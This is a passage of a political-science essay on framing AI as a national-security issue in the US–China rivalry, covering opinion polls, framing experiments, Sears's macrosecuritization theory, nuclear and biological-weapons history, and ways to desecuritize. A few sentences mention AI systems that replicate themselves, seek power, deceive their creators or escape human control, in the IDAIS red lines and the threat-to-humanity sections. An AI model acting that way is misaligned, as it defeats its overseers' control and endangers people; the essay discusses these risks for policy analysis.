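- The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants stronger copyright protection, commissioned a poll described by Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.
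- America's New Majority Project, a conservative project associated with the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, advises readers on how to use its data to argue against restrictions.
- Public First, a consultancy whose clients have included Google, ran the poll reported by Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*
- The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his AI commission, was Gallup's partner for the 2025 survey in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

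Four of these polls offered a choice between caution and speed:

| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% cautious, 9% fast |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 (TIME) | Use America's advantage to stop any country building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% cautious, 23% fast |
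| America's New Majority Project, undated | Limit AI development in the United States (asked after a warning about China taking the lead) | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% cautious, 33% fast |
| Public First, 2024 (Dupont and colleagues) | Develop AI responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | Develop AI rapidly to have the world's most powerful systems | 35% cautious, 43% fast |

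Gallup's result is the most persuasive, since its partner exists to keep the United States ahead, and 79% of Republicans still wanted to keep the rules. But the only drawback Gallup's question mentioned was slower development. Support for the cautious option was lowest in the Public First poll, where choosing it meant letting China lead. Change Research presented a similar drawback and still found a majority for caution, but it asked two years later, and about "stricter rules" instead of slowing down.

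A Politico poll from September 2026 found the public more torn. According to Taegan Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable. Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. So a large majority of Americans would probably accept slower progress, but perhaps only about half would accept losing to China.

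General support for regulation varies less with who conducts the poll. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, puts support at 66%, including 61% of Republicans. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, nearly 8 in 10 registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

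### Wanting the lead is different from accepting exceptional measures

People can strongly want their country to lead in AI and still oppose some ways of achieving that. RAND asked Americans how much they wanted to lead, whereas Change Research asked what trade-offs they would accept to do so. Securitization depends on the answer to the second question, because the audience has to accept measures it would normally refuse.

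People who would trade the lead for stricter rules probably don't think their survival depends on leading. In the terms of the bargaining example, they would like more than half but could accept less. Alternatively, they may fear AI itself even more than they fear China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Or they may doubt that stricter rules would mean losing the lead, in which case their answer is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice.

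RAND's survey also suggests that wanting the US to lead in AI and fearing China have different effects on whom people trust to manage it. RAND asked the same 2,000 people whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose someone picked a multinational or public–private partnership. People who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose each kind of manager on the list, including a multinational partnership. People who worried more about China leaned only towards the US government and private firms. However, a multinational partnership need not include China. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, while 14% wanted the United States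 to work alone.

The public does accept export controls, which are arguably an exceptional measure. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported them for AI software and hardware. Public First, which has a very different clientele, had found 64% in favour of banning exports of advanced AI to hostile governments. By contrast, only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI.

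The difference may arise because export controls cost chip companies money, while weaker safety rules expose everyone else to risk. On chips, the public may even be more willing than the White House to put security first, since the administration now considers sales to China case by case. But supporting a ban is easy for people who don't sell chips. A harder test would be to ask about the secrecy and government control that Aschenbrenner wanted. Pollsters have mostly asked about regulation and exports instead.

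### What changes when people read about the race

Polls can't show whether race framing changes minds, because the people who find it convincing may be those who already distrust China. Experiments avoid this problem by giving different messages to randomly assigned groups. The best-known one on AI dates back to June 2018, when the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford, ran it with 2,000 American adults.

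According to the Center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The control group read nothing else. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- **Pro-nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior National Security Council official.
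- **Risks of an arms race:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. This one quoted Elon Musk.
- **One common humanity:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. Here the quotation was from Stephen Hawking, on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilization.

Participants then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation.

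The articles changed little, except that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead of China, the closest of the three to a securitizing move, had no clear effect.

The experiment doesn't prove that race framing has no effect. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what an article added to that claim. Each message also came from a different speaker, so Musk's may have been persuasive because of who he was. And in 2018 few people had used anything like ChatGPT.

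America's New Majority Project found a bigger effect with a cruder method, asking people the same question before and after raising the threat of a Chinese lead. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. People had just heard one side of the argument, so the shift might not last. Wording can also move opinion this much without any mention of China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.

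More frightening messages aren't necessarily more persuasive. *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (McGillen, 2021) reports four experiments on securitizing moves in general, in which the most effective messages aroused fear and then reduced it. People whom a message left afraid were more likely to become defensive, for example by dismissing it or feeling manipulated, and they supported the security response less. Fear of death in general, as opposed to fear of a particular threat, had no effect. If this holds for AI, "China is catching up, and this programme will keep us ahead" should work better than "China is about to rule the world." Companies use the first form when they warn about China and then offer a product or a policy as the remedy.

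The newer experiments on AI and rivalry are too small to settle much. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 pilot with 199 Americans, found that participants were less willing to have the government encourage a technology if a foreign country owned it. The regression and the table of averages give opposite answers on whether participants were more willing when that country was friendly. Another pilot, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had only 42 participants. After reading about a national conflict driven by AI, they put the chance of a joint US–China research project at 20% instead of 13%. These figures are forecasts, so they don't show whether participants wanted such a project.

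### Opinion outside the United States

The best comparison of China and the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features separately so they could estimate how much each one affected participants' choices.

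Safety mattered most to respondents. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. People in China also leaned toward safety, but the effect was too weak to be statistically clear.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Years of race talk in the two leading AI powers might explain this difference, but so might their competitive position alone. Lundgren and Tallberg note a similar pattern in trade and environmental politics, where preferences reflect a country's competitive position. Across the full sample, the preference for international rules was also strongest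 for AI in warfare, where securitization should make people most reluctant to share control.

An earlier survey found Chinese students more open to working with the United States. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates will be influential. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without US–China cooperation, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race. These students are not typical of China, and they gave their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li point out that the government also prefers regulation and cooperation, so some students may have given the safe answer. Lawfare likewise warns against taking Chinese public acceptance of AI at face value, because people there don't form their views in an open information environment.

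Some publics seem to view AI in security terms. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. They expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose military AI, but these people were more likely to support it, perhaps because some people think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army should have it. Still, in every country, people were least willing to accept weapons that kill without human control. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, found that people in Taiwan were more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. Taiwan faces a direct military threat, so Americans might not react the same way.

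### Whether the public is the audience that counts

Securitization theorists disagree about who the audience is, but a government doesn't need majority support in the polls to act. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Trump still opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Ignoring the public on AI has carried fairly little political risk because, as Navigator Research notes, voters care more about inflation and the economy. That risk may be growing, because data centres became an issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

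Washington is more receptive to the race framing. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer of an "open secret" there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Abiri quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." Less than two months later, both voted to remove the ban on state AI laws. Legislators, like their voters, can endorse the race and still reject a measure justified by it.

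Officials may also differ from the public because the people who write export rules and defence budgets are mostly graduates. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than others did. In Pew's survey, 50% of graduates called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 39% of non-graduates.

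The audience that matters for most AI security policy is therefore a fairly small number of officials and legislators, who accept the race framing more readily than the public does. Public opinion matters more when a measure needs a vote in Congress or affects people's daily lives. Public opinion doesn't seem to rule out a deal with Beijing. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, support cooperation and engagement with China. But in the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. A president seeking voters' support for such an agreement would probably find it easier to defend losing a clear lead than to explain how anyone would know if China cheated.

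## Treating AI as a threat to humanity instead of a nation

Some of the Americans who would trade the lead in AI for stricter rules may fear AI more than they fear China. The referent object of their fear, meaning what needs protecting, is humanity rather than the United States. If an AI system that nobody can control could kill everyone, people in Beijing are in as much danger as people in Washington.

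Securitization on this scale is called macrosecuritization, an idea Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver set out in a 2009 article. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize it as one very large threat that organizes many smaller security concerns beneath it. During the Cold War, for example, governments came to treat regional conflicts as parts of a struggle between communism and the free world. Each bloc was larger than any state but saw the other as the threat, so macrosecuritization can divide the world as well as unite it. It unites rivals only when the referent object is humanity as a whole.

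Changing the referent object also changes the remedy. If a rival threatens the nation, the obvious remedy is to become stronger than the rival. That doesn't help when the technology itself is the danger, because the people of a country that wins the race to an uncontrollable system die with everyone else. Restraint by everyone able to build such a system would help, with some form of joint control so that each can check on the others. If both sides recognize the danger, they would also accept a wider range of deals, as in the earlier bargaining example.

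Buzan and Wæver doubted that humanity could compete with nations as a referent object. States and civilizations face clearly defined outsiders, which strengthens their sense of identity, but humanity has no outsiders. AI might be a partial exception, because an AI system that pursues its own goals is more like an opponent than climate change is.

### An alarming statement and a demanding one

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat framing because it names extinction, calls for urgent action and places AI alongside a danger that governments have met with exceptional measures.

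They class the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Western and Chinese scientists agree on joint statements, as risk framing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. In the Beijing statement, the scientists warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", but added that research and prudent international governance could mitigate most of them.

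These labels fit the wording of the statements better than their demands. The extinction statement proposes no particular measure, so it is only part of a securitizing move. The IDAIS scientists, by contrast, proposed red lines in Beijing against AI that can replicate itself, improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice statement added that developers must show their own governments that their systems won't cross such lines. It also suggested that states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards.

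Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. The Venice proposals are nearly as strict. Scientists from rival countries may find it easier to sign a calmly worded document, but it isn't clear that governments would accept such strict limits without more alarm.

### Why appeals to humanity usually fail

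*Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), a dissertation by the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, offers the most developed theory of why appeals to treat an issue as a threat to humanity's survival fail. Sears counts an appeal as a failure when someone with standing makes it and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger.

No world body has the authority to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears argued that two accounts of the danger compete for their leaders' attention. In one, the technology threatens everyone. In the other, a rival threatens the nation. The great powers can reach consensus when the first prevails, but when the second does, their fear of each other outweighs their fear of the technology. Three conditions influence which account wins:

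- **The stability of the distribution of power.** A government that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to worry about the rival.
- **Securitizing actors at home.** Scientists, generals, officials and companies compete to persuade the state, and some have much better access than others.
- **Leaders' beliefs.** A president may or may not think that the technology is a new kind of danger.

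Sears tested the theory on attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, on the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and on AI from 2014 onward.

### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

In 1944, before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the case to Churchill and Roosevelt that the bomb was a danger to everyone. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows how Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, moved toward this view. In December 1944 he advised against giving the Soviets atomic information unless they made real concessions in return, such as liberalizing their rule at home. By September 1945 he was proposing a covenant in which the Soviets would refrain from atomic development, while the West would share the peaceful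 uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb.

In March 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The authority would spread those facilities among countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

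General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued for treating atomic weapons as a matter of national security. In January 1946 he told Congress that without an enforceable ban, the United States and its allies needed exclusive supremacy. If atomic weapons were going to exist, he said, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most." He usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves controlled the secret information and could dismiss critics as ignorant of it. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to monopolize the world's uranium. Truman believed him, but the Soviets tested their first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

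News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 reduced American support for sharing control, and Soviet pressure on Turkey helped convince Truman that concessions would not work. He had chosen the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations. In June, Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". He spoke for humanity, but he had rewritten the terms to protect the United States, as *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) also describes. Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative five days later.

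| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and dangerous plants | An international authority owns and runs them | Private companies mine and refine; the authority owns or manages only potentially dangerous activities | No international ownership; one UN committee shares information and another checks compliance |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages once the authority exists | Kept until controls are in place, with a survey of Soviet resources first | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
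| Violations | Openness gives warning, and the spread of facilities limits the damage | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each state punishes them under its own law, and the veto stays |

Zaidi and Dafoe call the sequence of steps in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then stopped before giving up much itself. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The plan won ten votes in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By 1959 the superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

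All three of Sears's conditions favoured the national account. The war had upset the distribution of power, Groves had better access than the scientists who opposed him, and Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb had changed everything. It is harder to show that the national account caused the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined" because the two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. The United States wouldn't disarm before it could inspect, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspection while the United States stayed armed. Two governments that sincerely feared for humanity could have reached the same deadlock. Still, a president might have offered more for a deal if he had expected to lose the monopoly in four years rather than twenty.

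### Biological weapons, and the AI case

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Why fear matters in governing military AI* credits pressure from governments, scientists and public health organizations for the ban. But as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, states had first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons. The United States wanted to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire biological weapons, and with its large nuclear arsenal it had little to gain from a cheap weapon that poorer rivals could copy.

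Sears counted the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement among the great powers. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether it was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* is more favourable. Only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not openly admit to working on them. So the ban seems to have changed what most countries do, although it didn't stop the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most at the time. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, where two countries matter far more than the rest.

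Sears thought AI was following the same path as atomic energy, with governments competing for national supremacy. But he died in March 2023, about ten weeks before the extinction statement, so his third case doesn't cover the most prominent attempts to speak for humanity about AI.

### The case against *Situational Awareness*

One critic, applying Sears's theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, counts 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before AI progress accelerates sharply. The critic thinks he treats China as the enemy, whereas someone speaking for humanity would treat superintelligence as the enemy.

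Word counts are fairly weak evidence here too, since they partly reflect a text's subject. Aschenbrenner also wrote that he values American freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants many of them to flourish. He seems to see an American lead as a way to protect everyone's future, but a rival government will respond to the lead whatever the motive behind it.

The more interesting charge is that the essay helps create the race it describes. The project Aschenbrenner expected would be so expensive that a government would fund it only if persuaded that national survival was at stake, and he was trying to persuade it. Without that effort, the critic argues, superintelligence would take longer to arrive and a pause would mean giving up less. This part of the argument now looks weak, since private companies have kept advancing frontier AI without any such project.

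The critic also questions the hope that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to work on safety. A government that had built its lead by calling AI a matter of survival would have to abandon that view just when its advantage was greatest. The United States did not stop the Manhattan Project when Germany's bomb project failed, and in the 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

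Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that the rivalry exists whatever words people use. He considered a treaty and rejected it as unstable. He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could be permanent, and that secretly breaking the treaty would be too easy. The defenders are right at least that the essay cannot have started the rivalry, because Washington restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, twenty months before the essay appeared.

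The critic has a good answer on incentives, though. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner thought, a rival would have a strong motive to attack before anyone built it. Two governments that understood this might both prefer that nobody build it. They would also have a better starting point than in 1946, when the United States already had the bomb, because neither has superintelligence yet.

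The defenders are right that changing the vocabulary would not remove the incentive to cheat. But governments act on estimates of how large the prize is and how fast the rival is moving, and Groves's twenty-year estimate shows how much one confident official can distort them. An essay like Aschenbrenner's probably matters most through its effect on those estimates.

### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

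*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's theory to examine why nuclear weapons still exist. It points to two features of the bomb that AI may share.

First, people disagreed at the start about whether the bomb threatened humanity. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can still change course but doesn't yet know how much harm a technology will do. By the time it knows, armies, industries and alliances depend on the technology, and giving it up is very hard. AI is arguably at a similar stage now. Experts are still divided about the danger, while companies and armies are building AI into their work.

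The second feature is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but far worse when deterrence fails. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president who serves eight years has about a 92% chance of leaving office before it fails. Over a century, the chance of failure is about 63%. Each generation of leaders gets most of the benefit and passes most of the risk on to people who can't vote yet, so keeping the weapons can look sensible every time the question comes up.

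This theory is more pessimistic than Sears's, because even without hostility between great powers, leaders would have reason to put off dealing with a danger unlikely to arrive during their term. Voters don't put much pressure on them to act either. Surveys during and after the Cold War found that many Americans thought a nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among the country's biggest problems. American voters now seem to treat AI in much the same way.

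How well the comparison with nuclear weapons applies to AI depends on what kind of danger AI poses. Many researchers see superintelligence as a single dangerous transition, with most of the danger over once developers align it successfully. In that case, the risk would not keep accumulating as it does with nuclear weapons. But if every new system needs aligning again, or if alignment can wear off, each step could seem safe enough to take while the total risk kept growing.

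### When fear for the nation protects everyone

Sears mostly treated the national and humanity framings as rivals, but they sometimes lead to the same policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. The government would be acting to protect its own citizens, but preventing someone from making a pathogen would protect people in other countries too.

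Their other example is less clear-cut. Washington could require AI companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to stop China from copying them. Better security would also keep the models away from criminals and terrorists, but it would preserve the American lead, and Beijing might respond by racing harder.

One way to tell whether a measure treats AI as a threat to humanity or to a nation is to ask whether a government would want its rival to adopt the same measure. Washington should welcome Chinese screening of DNA orders. It would have mixed feelings about better security at Chinese laboratories, and it would not welcome Chinese export controls on materials that American chipmakers need. Measures that each side wants the other to adopt are a natural starting point for negotiations between governments that distrust each other.

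*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and argues that national security is the best framework for the whole problem. It predicts a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states hold back from destabilizing AI projects because rivals would sabotage them. It also recommends tracking AI chips to keep them from rogue actors. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe almost the same situation as a danger, since a state might strike a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead. Sabotage might enforce restraint if each side could see what the other was building and both agreed on which projects were intolerable. Without those conditions, it seems more likely to start a war than to enforce restraint.

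*Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), which discusses nuclear weapons, concludes that protecting humanity will succeed only if states present it as in their own national interest. The history of biological weapons supports this. People who want AI limits for humanity's sake therefore have to show a president that an uncontrolled system would kill the president's own citizens, and that beating China would not prevent it. They don't have to persuade the president to care equally about every country.

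### Who speaks for humanity

Governments and experts can also misuse the claim to speak for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that Sears's proposal to make humanity's survival a matter of security is itself a securitizing move, and so gives power to whoever defines the danger and chooses the response. This could produce a "hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity." They note that people have committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization, often after deciding that others did not fully belong to either.

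Corry, who had earlier introduced the idea of riskification, also sees a particular danger in combining the two framings. An emergency can end when a threat does, but risks never quite go away, so governments that use emergency powers against risks may never have a reason to give those powers up. Hobson and Corry's example is Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could make it easy to devastate civilization. In their view, the hypothesis leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

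Sears came to share some of this worry. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences between communities.

The Baruch Plan shows why the objection matters for bargaining. Baruch presented the plan as a way to save the world, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Beijing could see an American proposal to freeze AI development the same way if American companies had the best models at the time. The objection has less force against a plan that would require its author to give something up. According to Summerscales, the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, but Truman would not accept its requirement that the United States hand over its bombs and share its secrets.

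## What desecuritizing AI would involve

An appeal to humanity changes who is said to be in danger but keeps the language of survival, which the Copenhagen School would usually prefer to drop. Desecuritization means dropping that language and returning the issue to normal politics. The 1998 book, quoted in Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), describes this as shifting issues "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process".

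Desecuritizing an issue means that people stop asking whether they are safe from it, which is different from making them feel secure. Wæver pointed out in 1995 that security and insecurity both start from a threat and differ in whether people have an answer to it. Most Danes feel neither secure nor insecure about a German invasion, because they never think about one. A bigger American lead in AI might make Americans feel safer, but it wouldn't desecuritize AI, since they would still measure their safety by the lead.

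Wæver preferred desecuritization partly because declaring a threat gives governments special powers that they can easily use for their own purposes. He also suspected that desecuritization would solve more problems than securitization. But according to Hansen, he accepted that some prospects are bad enough that responsible people should securitize them.

Desecuritizing an issue on purpose is awkward because no speech can do it. A president who announces that Chinese AI no longer threatens American survival is still linking the two. Officials have to start talking about the issue in other terms and handling it by other means. Hansen warns that they may change only their language. For example, a politician can stop calling immigrants a threat and say instead that they are "better helped in their own environments", while keeping the same border controls.

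### Four ways out of the emergency

Hansen sorts the cases that scholars have studied into four forms: stabilization, replacement, rearticulation and silencing.

Stabilization means that two sides calm a conflict that neither expects to resolve. The main example is the détente between East and West, from which Wæver developed the idea of desecuritization. Communist governments treated ordinary contact with the West, such as family visits, as a danger to the state. West German chancellor Willy Brandt responded with Ostpolitik, a policy of opening to the East. In treaties signed from 1970 onward, West Germany accepted the borders that the Second World War had left. Brandt described this as "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo." Because Communist governments now had less reason to fear for their borders, they had less excuse to treat such contact as subversion.

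The Helsinki Accords of 1975 continued this work. Wæver reads their provisions on human rights and human contacts as a negotiation over how much a government could still block in the name of security. The peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the aim as turning threats into challenges. Wæver doesn't think détente brought down the communist governments in 1989, but he argues that it softened them. Critics of détente fairly complained that it reassured rulers who had no right to be in power.

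For AI, stabilization would mean that Washington and Beijing each accept that the other will remain a leading AI power. They could then return medical AI, student visas and most joint research to ordinary politics while still competing over military systems. This would reopen bargaining. However, Wæver wrote in the 1980s that détente was possible only "when the fundamental structure is stable," and the comparison is weak here because AI, unlike borders, changes every few months. The two governments would first have to agree to keep some part of AI development fixed, for example by limiting the largest training runs.

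Replacement means one threat fades as another takes its place. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran calmed in the 2000s while northern Iraq became a security issue. The political theorist Andreas Behnke thinks this always happens, because a political community needs an enemy to define itself against. Wæver's example of postwar Europe is more hopeful, because the threat Europeans united against was their own past.

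Terrorists and criminals are the obvious replacement threat in AI. Members of the American and Chinese delegations to an unofficial dialogue jointly wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Two governments that fear the same terrorists can bargain over screening DNA orders or sharing warnings about cyberattacks, though they would still disagree about who should lead. Replacement could also go badly, for example if Washington relaxed about AI but began to describe Chinese biotechnology in the same terms.

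Rearticulation goes further because it settles the grievance behind the fear. Denmark and the German states fought two wars over their border in the nineteenth century. After a referendum in 1920 and later policies to protect the minorities on each side, hardly anyone eventually argued about the border. Mikhail Gorbachev tried something similar in 1987, when his Murmansk Initiative took non-military Arctic issues off the Soviet security agenda.

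Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) that a focus on shared risks could recast the United States and China from competitors into "co-risk bearers". That would change how the relationship is described, but the grievance would remain until each side could check that the other wasn't building a system to dominate it. If they could, rearticulation would open up more deals than any other form of desecuritization. The precedents aren't very encouraging, because each involved a state in a weaker position than the United States or China is in now. Germany had just lost a war in 1920, and the Soviet economy was failing in 1987.

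Silencing means that people stop talking about an issue without resolving it. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programmes treated women who had fought as victims or camp followers. Male fighters got money to rejoin civilian life because officials worried they might restart the war, but many of the women did not get it. Silencing would happen with AI if a summit left chips off the agenda and issued an uncontroversial statement about AI in farming. Licensing officers would still refuse the same exports, and countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which the November chip rule also covers, would have even less chance to object.

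A silenced dispute can also come back. Yugoslavia's communist government suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbs and Croats had committed during the Second World War, and nationalists exploited them in the late 1980s. But Hansen allows that a short silence can help when an issue is so charged that any public debate would inflame it. For example, engineers from both countries might more easily agree on what counts as an AI accident if no politicians were watching.

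### AI, the rival or a single issue

Hardly anyone wants to desecuritize AI in the literal sense, which would require governments to treat even autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and systems that nobody can control as ordinary policy issues, like farm subsidies. Much of AI policy in both countries is already normal politics, so there is less to undo than the phrase suggests.

Desecuritizing the rival is more useful for bargaining. American officials could keep treating some AI systems as extremely dangerous but stop treating Chinese progress as a threat to American survival. In the earlier model, this would make a split possible by lowering the share that each side thinks it needs to be safe. But officials who work on AI can't do this alone, because the hostility also comes from disputes over Taiwan, trade and human rights.

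Ceasing to treat a single AI issue as an emergency would require much less of a US president than declaring China harmless. Aircraft accidents kill people, yet airlines report safety problems under routine rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report how they trained and tested their largest models, resembled ordinary practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Two governments could exchange reports of AI failures in the same way without changing their opinion of each other, though the gains would be small at first.

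### The case for changing the framing

The argument for desecuritizing AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Framing AI as a matter of national survival blocks compromise.
2. The people who use this framing can change it.
3. Changing it would not raise the danger.
4. Therefore, they should change it.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, presents much of this argument in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026). Xiao argues that the race narrative treats AI as zero-sum, although both countries rely on shared supply chains, researchers and open-source software. Xiao adds that the narrative rewards speed, so developers and governments share less about safety, and that it leads each side to interpret the other's precautions as hostile moves.

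Xiao adds that an AI malfunction may look like an attack, and that officials may have very little time to tell the difference. This is the most persuasive part of the case because even a government that completely distrusts its rival wants to know whether a blackout was an accident. The point about shared supply chains is weaker because each side can also cut off the other's supplies.

Xiao proposes separating risk management from the competition over capabilities, starting with exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a channel for reporting incidents. The separation would be hard to maintain, because a thorough safety test also reveals what a model can do. Another obstacle is that, according to Xiao's *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust, whereas Chinese officials tend to want trust before they accept the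 rules. Cooperation limited to shared risks is meant to get around this by requiring very little trust. Xiao blames the securitization of AI largely on Washington and passes over Beijing's contribution, including its export controls on rare earths.

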